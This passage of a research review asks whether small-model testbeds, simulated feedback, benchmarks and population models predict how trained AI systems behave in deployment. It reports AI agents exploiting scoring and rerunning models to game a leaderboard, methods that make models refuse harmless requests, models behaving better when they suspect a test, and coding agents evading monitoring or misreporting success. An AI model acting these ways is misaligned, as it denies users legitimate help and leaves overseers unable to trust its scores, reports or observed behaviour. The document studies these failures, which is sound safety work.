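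The same study suggests a cheaper check than a trial with people, which is to test every method on a simulator that played no part in its training. In conversations with the role-playing simulator, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, at 88.5 and 88.7. With a second simulator, built from a separate collection of real messages and not used to train either assistant, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. This check would have exposed the failure, but it can't expose a mistake that both simulators share. The human trial also covered only writing tasks with one small assistant.

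The evidence is thinner for simulated annotators. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model was given some of a person's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained models on human preferences and on GPT preferences, then measured how well they reproduced the answers that people in different countries give to questions about values. Training on human preferences preserved this ability more consistently. This is a reason to expect some methods to rank differently under the two kinds of feedback, although the study didn't compare rankings.

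All these comparisons treat human judgments as the truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often are not, because annotators facing a complex question about values may have no settled preference and make up an answer on the spot. In AlpacaFarm, where the instructions were fairly simple, a person still disagreed with the majority of three others about a third of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which a simulator ought to reproduce, and some is noise. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would help separate the two, and would show how closely any simulator could be expected to match their judgments.

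## Small-model testbeds tried on larger, production and deployed models

Comparing simulated feedback with human feedback tests a testbed's judges, but not whether a method that works on a model with a few billion parameters also works on the much larger models that companies release. Two 2026 studies on Anthropic's alignment research blog tested this. In both, automated alignment researchers searched for training methods on small models, and human researchers then tried some of the best methods on larger ones. In the first study, the gain nearly disappeared on a production model. In the second, the methods still produced gains on models up to 4.7 times larger.

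### Weak-to-strong supervision

As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, people will have to train them with judgments that are sometimes wrong. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale stand-in for this problem. A small model, the weak teacher, replaces the human supervisor and labels examples, for instance by marking which of two chat answers is better. Researchers then train a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. A student that only copies its teacher will be no better than the teacher, but researchers hope the student already has enough ability to learn the task and ignore the mistakes.

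The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.25. At 79%, its PGR would be 0.95. A 1-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would change the PGR by 0.05. If the teacher and the ceiling were only 4 points apart, the same error would change it by 0.25.

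Computing a PGR requires correct labels. These exist for the testbed but not for the real problem, so developers can't simply repeat the measurement there.

### A large gain on small models and almost none on Sonnet 4

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The pair had a large gap to recover, and each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97, almost as good as training on correct labels.

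The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so they were searching with feedback from the test data. They also exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting the number of submissions only helped when the limit was very strict.

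A standard way to catch such shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. This failed on the math and coding tasks, where methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the test. For example, the most frequent answer to a math problem is often correct. That can be just as true of problems from another source, so testing on them doesn't reveal the shortcut. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the search because it was harder to exploit, and they recommend testing any method found this way on entirely new datasets.

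Two methods that the agents had found on the chat task were also tested on math and code, with their settings retuned but the methods themselves unchanged. The best chat method worked on both, while the other worked on math but failed on code. The failed method relied heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker on code. So a method can fail to transfer even when the model stays the same size.

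The researchers then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method tries to identify the teacher's wrong labels. It first measures how strongly the untrained student prefers one answer to the other, using several prompts and both orders of the answers. It then estimates when the teacher tends to make mistakes, such as when the teacher is unsure or the student disagrees. It combines the two into a corrected probability for each label, trains the student on those probabilities, and repeats the correction with the trained student's predictions.

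On a production dataset of preferences about helpfulness, the best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that the model could have judged the answers better than it did with their method. They had only asked it to reply with a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason first, or measuring the probability it assigned to each full answer, might have produced a stronger signal.

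This explanation is plausible but untested. It also fits the earlier failure on code, where a method depended on a signal that was weak in the new setting. For a developer, though, it matters little whether the method or its adaptation was at fault. If a method needs more research before it works on the production model, its testbed score overstates what the developer will gain by adopting it.

The Sonnet 4 experiment also provides little evidence about how the methods rank. The researchers tested only the agents' method on that model and report no result for the human-tuned ones, so the agents' method might still have ranked first, even if every method would have gained almost nothing.

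A small testbed can also reject a method that would work at scale. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the student worked examples in its prompt, mostly failed in the search because the small models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues point out that these methods might work on stronger models. Researchers who tried only the testbed's most successful methods on a large model would never find out.

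### Ten alignment failures and several benchmarks each

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents a broader task covering ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, they chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

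Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which benchmarks would count but never saw the test questions. They also couldn't use a stronger model to write training data.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed:

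closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of the distance. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the k-th root of the product of the k fractions. If a method closes 40%, 40% and 5% on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 28% but its geometric mean is 20%. If it fails to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

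To see whether this breadth mattered, the researchers ran a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but it closed just 2.0% on one of the other two and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each working on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change from its winning method on the measures it hadn't optimized was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

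A testbed that scores only one benchmark can also favor methods that make models refuse too much. On the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, the methods the researchers rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80% of the distance, compared with 29% for the methods they accepted.

### What carried over to larger models

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, whose name the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. From the leading methods, the researchers then picked the one with the best held-out score and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, where it still improved the held-out score.

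The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents scenarios meant to provoke a failure and a judge model scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length, on both small and larger models. Petri is a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark because they hadn't used Petri to choose these methods.

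This is good evidence that the methods do something useful beyond the benchmarks used to develop them. But every test compared the method with an untrained model. A developer choosing between two promising methods needs to know whether the one that does better on a small model also does better on a large one. These tests can't show that, because the researchers tested only one method per failure on the larger model.

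They came closest to testing a ranking when they audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, all on the small models. They ran 100 Petri audits per method for two failures. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
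| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Among the trained methods, the leaderboard orders 11 of the 12 pairs the same way as Petri. But within the top half, a higher rank brought little or no further improvement. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the median method, although the difference is well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the median method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to distinguish a real plateau from slow improvement. If the plateau is real, a developer could choose among the top half by another measure, such as how well a method preserves the model's other abilities, and lose little safety.

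Luck is one likely reason for the plateau, because the winning score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. That biases it upward, for the same reason that the best simulated score overstates the real gain. The researchers acknowledge this bias when comparing the agents with 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, but the people could not revise theirs after seeing a result. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and two-thirds of the 39 involved such reruns. None of the 39 became a reported method.

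Each agent also had to write a short paper before training, describing its method's motivation, training objective and data but no results. The system then froze the text, and a monitor rejected methods whose code differed materially from the description. This stops an agent from inventing an explanation to fit the result. It also leaves a record of how many methods the agents tried, but it doesn't reduce the bias from picking the best of 150, since all 150 had papers.

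### A capability check that missed drops of 10 points

Chen and colleagues also tested every trained model on general knowledge, grade-school math and following instructions, to see whether the remedies harmed other abilities. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for a trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so the score has to fall by almost 13 points before the intervals separate. The researchers put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

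Some capability was probably lost. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about one time in 1,000. The check does not distinguish a method that lowers the score by 10 points from one that does not lower it at all, so the leaderboard may give an advantage to methods that improve safety by making the model less useful. Comparing the two models question by question would detect smaller losses without further testing, because both answer the same questions.

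### Searching directly on an Opus 4.8 checkpoint

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by running the search on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues tried this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's production training. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, and could create training data but not new training methods. The score came from a Petri audit covering all ten failures.

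In around 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive for so little data, but the comparison favors the agents because they used the Petri score to choose between solutions, so it is no longer an independent test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

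Excessive refusal was again a problem in similar week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected the submission with the highest combined safety score, 48.0, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted scored 21.6.

### Why the two studies may have reached different results

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
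|---|---|---|
| Score that guided the search | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Small model | 4 billion parameters | 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Larger model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large |
| Methods tried on the larger model | One | One for each of ten failures |
| Result on the larger model | 0.5 points better, within noise | Better than no training |

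Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The best-supported explanation is the number of benchmarks, since the methods produced by the single-benchmark experiments failed on other benchmarks. But those experiments kept the model the same, so they don't show that using more benchmarks helps a method transfer to a larger model.

The difference in scale probably matters too. A model 4.7 times as large as the 4-billion-parameter student would have about 19 billion parameters. Sonnet 4 is almost certainly much larger than that, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. Its training system and data also differed from the testbed's.

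The methods also needed different things from the model. The one that failed on Sonnet 4 needed the model to have clear preferences between two answers before training. In the second study, 74% of the methods trained the model on its own answers, often written under conditions that made it behave well. Larger models usually write better answers, so these methods may become easier to apply as models grow.

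A useful test would run five or six methods from different parts of each leaderboard on the same larger model and compare the resulting ranking with the testbed's. A random order of five methods would match the testbed's one time in 120, so even a five-method match would be stronger evidence than the four-method match in AlpacaFarm.

### Checking the outcome measure against real use

A ranking of training methods that holds on a large model is still only as reliable as the measure used to produce it. Benchmarks and Petri audits are proxies for how a model behaves with the public. OpenAI can compare such measures with real use because it has its users' conversations.

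*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's method. Researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, keep the earlier turns, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the new model misbehaves. People outside the company don't have those conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024.

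The researchers had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A language model checked the replies for 19 kinds of problem, from harmful content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers compared the rate of each problem with estimates from at least 200,000 real conversations per model.

The predicted rates were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Because the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, predictions from WildChat can still separate common problems from rare ones, even though the data is years out of date. Using WildChat also reproduced a problem specific to GPT‑5.1, which had learned to use web search as a calculator.

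To choose between models or training methods, however, a developer needs to compare how often the same problem occurs with each. When the researchers ranked the five models separately for each kind of problem, the WildChat and real rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57. Very roughly, that means ordering three in four pairs of models correctly, where guessing would get half. This is useful for a first screening, but a developer who picked a model on this alone would often pick the wrong one.

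The predictions were much worse for agentic problems, which arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Errors for the six most agentic categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges with no tools, so they offer few opportunities for a model to claim it has finished work that it hasn't. A testbed that scores chat replies also offers few such opportunities.

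Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat, which uses ordinary conversations, with Petri, which uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious failures. The two measures ranked 11 models from several companies in almost the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.973. Agreement between such different measures seems to support both, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions and whether it admits uncertainty. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, dangerous behavior. The models also come from different generations, and newer ones generally scored better on both measures, so the wide spread among the models may inflate the correlation, as it did in AlpacaFarm.

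If the cautious reading is right, it also weakens the second Anthropic study. A method could improve a small model's Petri score by making the model better behaved in ordinary ways, without much effect on the deception or power seeking that the audit is meant to detect.

### The same model in different products

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that no test of a model by itself can settle how a product built on it will behave. They write deployed behavior as

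B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it (its instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including who uses it and who oversees them. Their example is two medical assistants that run on the same model. The first passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The second requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave differently, and since the model is identical, no measurement of the model alone can tell them apart.

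This argument is hard to dispute logically, but it is about how a product behaves. A ranking of methods is a weaker claim, and the argument casts doubt on it only if the software helps some models more than others.

Vishwarupe and colleagues found some evidence that the software around a model can change how it compares with other models. They put three models in four kinds of software and had people rate 180 conversations, partly on how well the model helped users check its answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to encourage this raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT‑4o at 0.33, so the gap between the two models grew from 0.09 to 1.67 points. The experiment had only 15 conversations for each combination of model and software, and it compared different companies' models instead of one model trained in different ways. Still, a developer could easily test each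 training method on a shortlist with the instructions and tools of the actual product.

They also audited 16 well-known benchmarks and found that none measured whether a model helps users check its answers. A testbed ranking based on these benchmarks can't account for that quality, even if it combines all 16.

One objection is that companies already measure their products directly, through user reactions and controlled trials. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks and repeat visits measure what the company wants, which may differ from what is good for the user. For example, trial users liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update. Another objection is that tests of whole products are hard to compare because products differ. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing every model in the same few standard software setups. This would make the comparisons fair, but someone would still have to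 show that the setups resemble real products.

### Models that suspect a test

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, gives evidence against this. It reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and one concern is that models often suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test will make it look better behaved than it is in use.

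This matters for choosing a training method because a method that makes the model behave well everywhere can earn the same score as one that teaches it to recognize tests and behave well in them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over which of these effects explains the better behavior of newer Claude models.

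Experiments that manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested have had mixed results. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and found that all six models did worse, not better, in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially one way, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate the other way.

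The gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose, so that mistake could lower a model's ranking.

Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The added line doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

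Small-model testbeds may miss this problem. Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters are probably worse at recognizing a test than the largest models, so a method could work as intended on a small model but teach a large one to spot tests. Researchers also can't assume that the models they use will stay unaware of being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within months.

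In their searches on large models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased signs of test awareness in the audit conversations. This check can miss a model that suspects a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic has looked for such hidden suspicion by examining models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit conversations, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. To correct a method ranking, developers would need that estimate for every method they compare.

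They would also need data from real use to get it. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any measure of test awareness, whether based on what a model says or on its internal activity, has to be checked against the model's behavior after release. For coding agents, some of this data is public. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% and of agents misrepresenting their success in roughly another 2%. At rates this low, distinguishing a method that halves the problem from one that has no effect takes more than 2,000 real sessions with each method.

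## Population models that cannot be checked directly

Abstract population models can compare testing policies over many generations of AI systems, but nobody can rerun the AI industry's history under different policies to see which would have worked better. Researchers therefore have to judge these models without knowing how the policies really rank.

### Beliefs, test signals and selection

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats each AI system as a collection of beliefs, each represented by two numbers. The true value v is the good or harm the belief does in the world, and the alignment signal a is how much it helps or hurts the system's score on an alignment test. A belief with a negative value and a positive signal counts as deceptive because it does harm but raises the test score, though no intent to deceive is involved.

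In the basic version, values and signals both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a parameter ρ sets the correlation between them. At ρ = 1 the test measures true value perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it measures something unrelated. The program makes each belief from two independent standard normal draws, Z₁ and Z₂:

v = Z₁

a = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·Z₂

Each generation of systems then takes a test. A system's score on each question is the average signal of the beliefs that the question activates, weighted by how strongly it activates each one. The system's fitness F is its average score over the questions. F does not depend on true value, so selection acts only on test scores.

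The program decides which systems to copy by softmax selection. The chance that system i becomes the parent of a new system is

pᵢ = e^(βFᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βFⱼ)

where β is the selection pressure. If two systems score 0.5 and 0.3, the better one is 1.2 times as likely to be copied at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 15. The new system inherits all its parent's beliefs. If mutation is switched on, the program swaps some of them for others from a common pool.

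Eicher built the model in five levels. Level 0 varies ρ and β one at a time, and Level 1 varies them together. Level 2 draws beliefs from three clusters instead of one cloud. Level 3 adds mutation and lets a question activate similar beliefs together. Level 4 lets the test and the tester's skill change over time. Eicher uses copying to represent building a new AI model from an older one's weights or data, mutation to represent new fine-tuning, and selection pressure to represent the influence of benchmark scores on deployment and funding.

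### A formula that checks the sampling code

The starting share of deceptive beliefs follows from simple geometry. Plot Z₁ horizontally and Z₂ vertically. The points are equally dense in every direction, so the share that falls in any wedge from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by a full circle. Beliefs with negative value lie to the left of the vertical axis. Beliefs with a positive signal lie on one side of a line through the centre, which is horizontal at ρ = 0 and tilts towards the vertical as ρ rises. The deceptive beliefs fill the wedge between that line and the vertical axis. Its angle is arccos(ρ), so

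deceptive share = arccos(ρ) / 2π = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

At ρ = 0 the wedge is a quarter of the circle, so 25% of beliefs start out deceptive. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60° and the share is 16.7%, and at ρ = 0.8 the angle is about 37° and the share is 10.2%. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, so even at ρ = 0.8, about one in five of the beliefs that look good is harmful.

Eicher uses the formula to check the program before selection begins. Suppose a programmer forgot the square root and multiplied Z₂ by (1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.8, the deceptive share would then be about 6.7% instead of 10.2%, a difference large enough to detect in a sample of a few thousand beliefs. The bug has no effect at ρ = 0, so the check has to be run at several correlations.

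This check is verification, not validation, because the formula and the program both assume that values and signals are jointly normal. They would agree even if nothing in a real AI system resembled a belief with two numbers. The check also doesn't cover the code for selection, mutation or changing tests, and the formula doesn't apply to the three clusters that Eicher uses from Level 2 onwards, where the more striking results appear.

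### What selection did to the beliefs

When the beliefs formed a single cloud, the correlation ρ had the largest effect. The final deceptive share averaged 34.7% at ρ = 0 and fell steadily to zero at ρ = 1. Average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 over the same range. Test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the test was perfect or useless.

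At ρ = 0, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 34.7% because half of the beliefs at every signal level are harmful when there is no correlation. Removing beliefs with negative signals therefore moves the deceptive share from a quarter towards a half. Selection pressure made little difference, and the final share stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all settings of β. Eicher calls it "relatively trivial" that a better examiner leaves fewer deceptive beliefs, although even at ρ = 0.8 the outcome varied between runs.

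In the three-cluster version, benign beliefs are centred on a value of 0.7 and a signal of 0.7, neutral beliefs on 0.1 and 0.2, and deceptive beliefs on −0.7 and 0.7. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, which Eicher calls troubling. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that deception tripled. The 10% counts beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% counts all beliefs with negative value and a positive signal, whichever cluster they came from. Many neutral beliefs meet this definition because their cluster is centred so close to zero. For illustration, if value and signal were uncorrelated within each cluster, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the benign and neutral clusters split the remaining 90% equally, about 24% of beliefs would count as deceptive before any selection.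 Selection would then have added only about 8 percentage points.

When each cluster supplied a third of the beliefs, the final true value was close to zero. This result also follows almost directly from where Eicher placed the clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, so the test mainly removes neutral ones. That leaves equal numbers of beliefs worth about +0.7 and −0.7, which cancel out.

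Adding mutation raised test scores at β = 15 from 0.698 to 0.962, because selection kept receiving new beliefs to choose from. True value did not rise with test scores; it was −0.058 at β = 1 and −0.083 at β = 15. Eicher takes this drop as a sign that stronger selection does harm, but it could be noise. If these runs varied as much as the three-cluster ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 50 runs would be 0.025, as large as the drop. It is safer to conclude only that test scores rose substantially while true value did not improve.

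### A ranking of interventions with the pairs missing

Level 4 comes closest to ranking methods, since it compares six ways of changing the process with a baseline. Mutation alone raised the test score by 0.150. A test that kept adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 without significantly changing the test score. With an improving evaluator, the correlation between signals and true value rose during the run. Only combining all three improved true value and reduced deception without a significant loss of test score.

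| Change from baseline | Improving evaluator alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | −0.101 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| True value | +0.048 (borderline) | +0.122 |
| Deceptive share | −0.044 | −0.087 |

Eicher describes this as a synergy in which each mechanism makes up for the others' weaknesses. (The paper's conclusion wrongly says that all three measures improved; the test score did not.) The three interventions can be combined in eight ways, and Eicher ran five of them: none, each one alone, and all three. Eicher leaves the three pairs for future work. The pairs matter because the adaptive test might contribute nothing. Mutation supplies the new beliefs that an improving evaluator needs to choose from, so those two could do as well or better without the test, which did harm on its own. Finding out would take about 150 more runs of a program that needs little compute.

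Eicher ran each setting about 50 times with different random seeds and used permutation tests to check that the differences were not due to chance. Each test shuffled the labels on two sets of runs 10,000 times to measure how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the observed one, with a correction for making 18 comparisons. These tests establish only how the program behaves, because with enough runs even a tiny difference built into a program becomes statistically significant.

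Eicher did not fit the model to data from real AI systems, and reports no docking, a check that compares an independent rebuild of a model with the original. The code is public, which would help anyone attempting a rebuild. Fitting the model to data would be harder because it requires measuring ρ. Sheahan and Carroll's correlation of 0.57 between public-chat predictions and real use compares whole models, whereas ρ describes the beliefs inside them. It is unclear how anyone would count the beliefs in a neural network.

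### Farmers with written principles

In other population models, language models make the decisions. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates farms that grow barley or hops. A farm needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer, and then chooses how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each farm follows a constitution, a short list of written principles that its trading partner can see. Farms that invest more win more new farms, which inherit their principles, so giving more beer to humans puts a farm at a disadvantage.

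Chassang ran 100 farms for 100 rounds, with 10 random seeds for each of four starting constitutions. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions.

| Starting constitution | Main rule | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 |
| Altruistic enforcer | Also refuse partners who don't promise humans 40% | 21.6% | 3,412 |
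| Norm enforcer | Also refuse partners who aren't selective in the same way | 26.7% | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Relax these rules when others give little | 33.0% | 4,334 |

Humans got almost the same amount of beer under the two middle constitutions (p = 0.86), because norm enforcers turned down so many trades that they brewed less. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions.

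The pragmatic constitution came from a mathematical version of the game. Suppose a fraction u of farms is selfish and the rest are enforcers, who give humans a share s of their beer. Enforcers trade only with each other, so a selfish farm can invest u on average and an enforcer (1 − s)(1 − u). With s = 0.5, selfish farms have the advantage once they exceed a third of the population, while enforcers need more than two-thirds. A run of chance events can therefore push the population into selfishness more easily than out of it. Pragmatic enforcers avoid this by dropping the behavior that puts them at a disadvantage when they are outnumbered. The pragmatic constitution then came first in the simulation, which is a success for the theory, although both models share the same invented game.

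Each round, the program replaced 40 of the 100 farms, and each constitution had a 25% chance of having one of its ten slots rewritten from scratch. Chassang chose these high rates to cut costs by speeding up evolution, but they may also have shaped the results. A given principle has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten each round, so it has only an 8% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Suppose competition had no effect, and farms gave humans half their beer until the sharing principle was overwritten and nothing afterwards. Humans would then receive about 18% of the beer over the whole run, not far above the altruists' 13.9%. Rewriting alone could explain most of the collapse of simple altruism. One could separate the effects of rewriting and competition by running a version in which new farms go to random parents.

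The enforcers did better than 18%, which suggests that refusing trade helps. But their constitutions also mention sharing in several principles, so a single rewrite is less likely to erase it.

Chassang repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, and got the same order. Chassang also ran gpt-5-mini once per constitution under each of two rewriting rules. The pragmatic constitution came first and the altruist last both times, but the middle two swapped places, and one run each is too few to say why. Chassang also acknowledges that such simulations depend on the wording of their prompts. Within this game, the evidence supports the top and bottom of the ranking but does not settle the order of the middle two.

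### A validation protocol without real outcomes

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market around AI benchmarks. Six AI companies, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers interact over 40 monthly rounds. The researchers ask whether keeping test questions private narrows the gap between a company's benchmark scores and its customers' satisfaction. When they made all 13 benchmarks private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three.

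The gap can widen because private questions may test a different mix of abilities. Suppose a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a company's product rates 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning, for a score of 0.57. If the private questions weight the two equally, the same product scores 0.60. If the benchmark score already overstated what customers got, the new score overstates it further.

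The validation protocol begins with a standard of accuracy. Dave and colleagues require the simulation to reproduce the direction of each effect and the order of the privacy policies, but not the size of the gaps between policies. This standard is sensible for a simulator meant to rank options.

They then trace each assumption to its source and grade it. An assumption is "calibrated" if they fitted it to outside data, "anchored" if literature or data support its general form, and "stipulated" if they chose it themselves. For example, the three-round delay before private scores appear is calibrated to the roughly three months that leading AI companies typically take to improve their best score on a benchmark. The weights that connect benchmarks to abilities are stipulated, even though every score depends on them. Of the 12 assumptions they list for the main result, one is calibrated and six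 are entirely stipulated.

To check that the design made sense, the researchers next compared the actors' incentives with documented ones and looked for several familiar patterns in the output. They did not ask people in the industry whether they recognized themselves in the model.

To aid verification, the program keeps the true abilities and benchmark weights where no prompt can draw on them, and it logs the agents' reasoning. If a language model returns a malformed answer, the program repeats the call, up to three attempts in total. Fewer than 2% of calls in each run failed all three. A further audit, PIMMUR, covers problems specific to simulations with language models. It checks whether the agents have distinct backgrounds, interact, remember earlier rounds, receive neutral instructions, remain unaware of the hypothesis and have some grounding in real behavior. No prompt mentions "gaming",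 for instance, since the word might lead agents to act out the expected result.

Finally, the researchers compare versions of the simulation with each other:

- They replaced the language models with simple rules, and the direction of the effect matched on 12 of 13 benchmarks. The ordering of the privacy policies also held with two other language models.
- They gave the private questions the same weights as the public ones, leaving only the reporting delay and noise. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs.
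- They scored the companies' final abilities under both sets of weights. In the rule-based runs, this rescoring alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect.

The rescoring result makes the agreement between rules and language models weaker evidence. Both versions use the same scoring formula, and if that formula produces nearly all of the effect, the two versions would mostly agree however the companies made decisions. Dave and colleagues point out that this comparison does not test the scoring.

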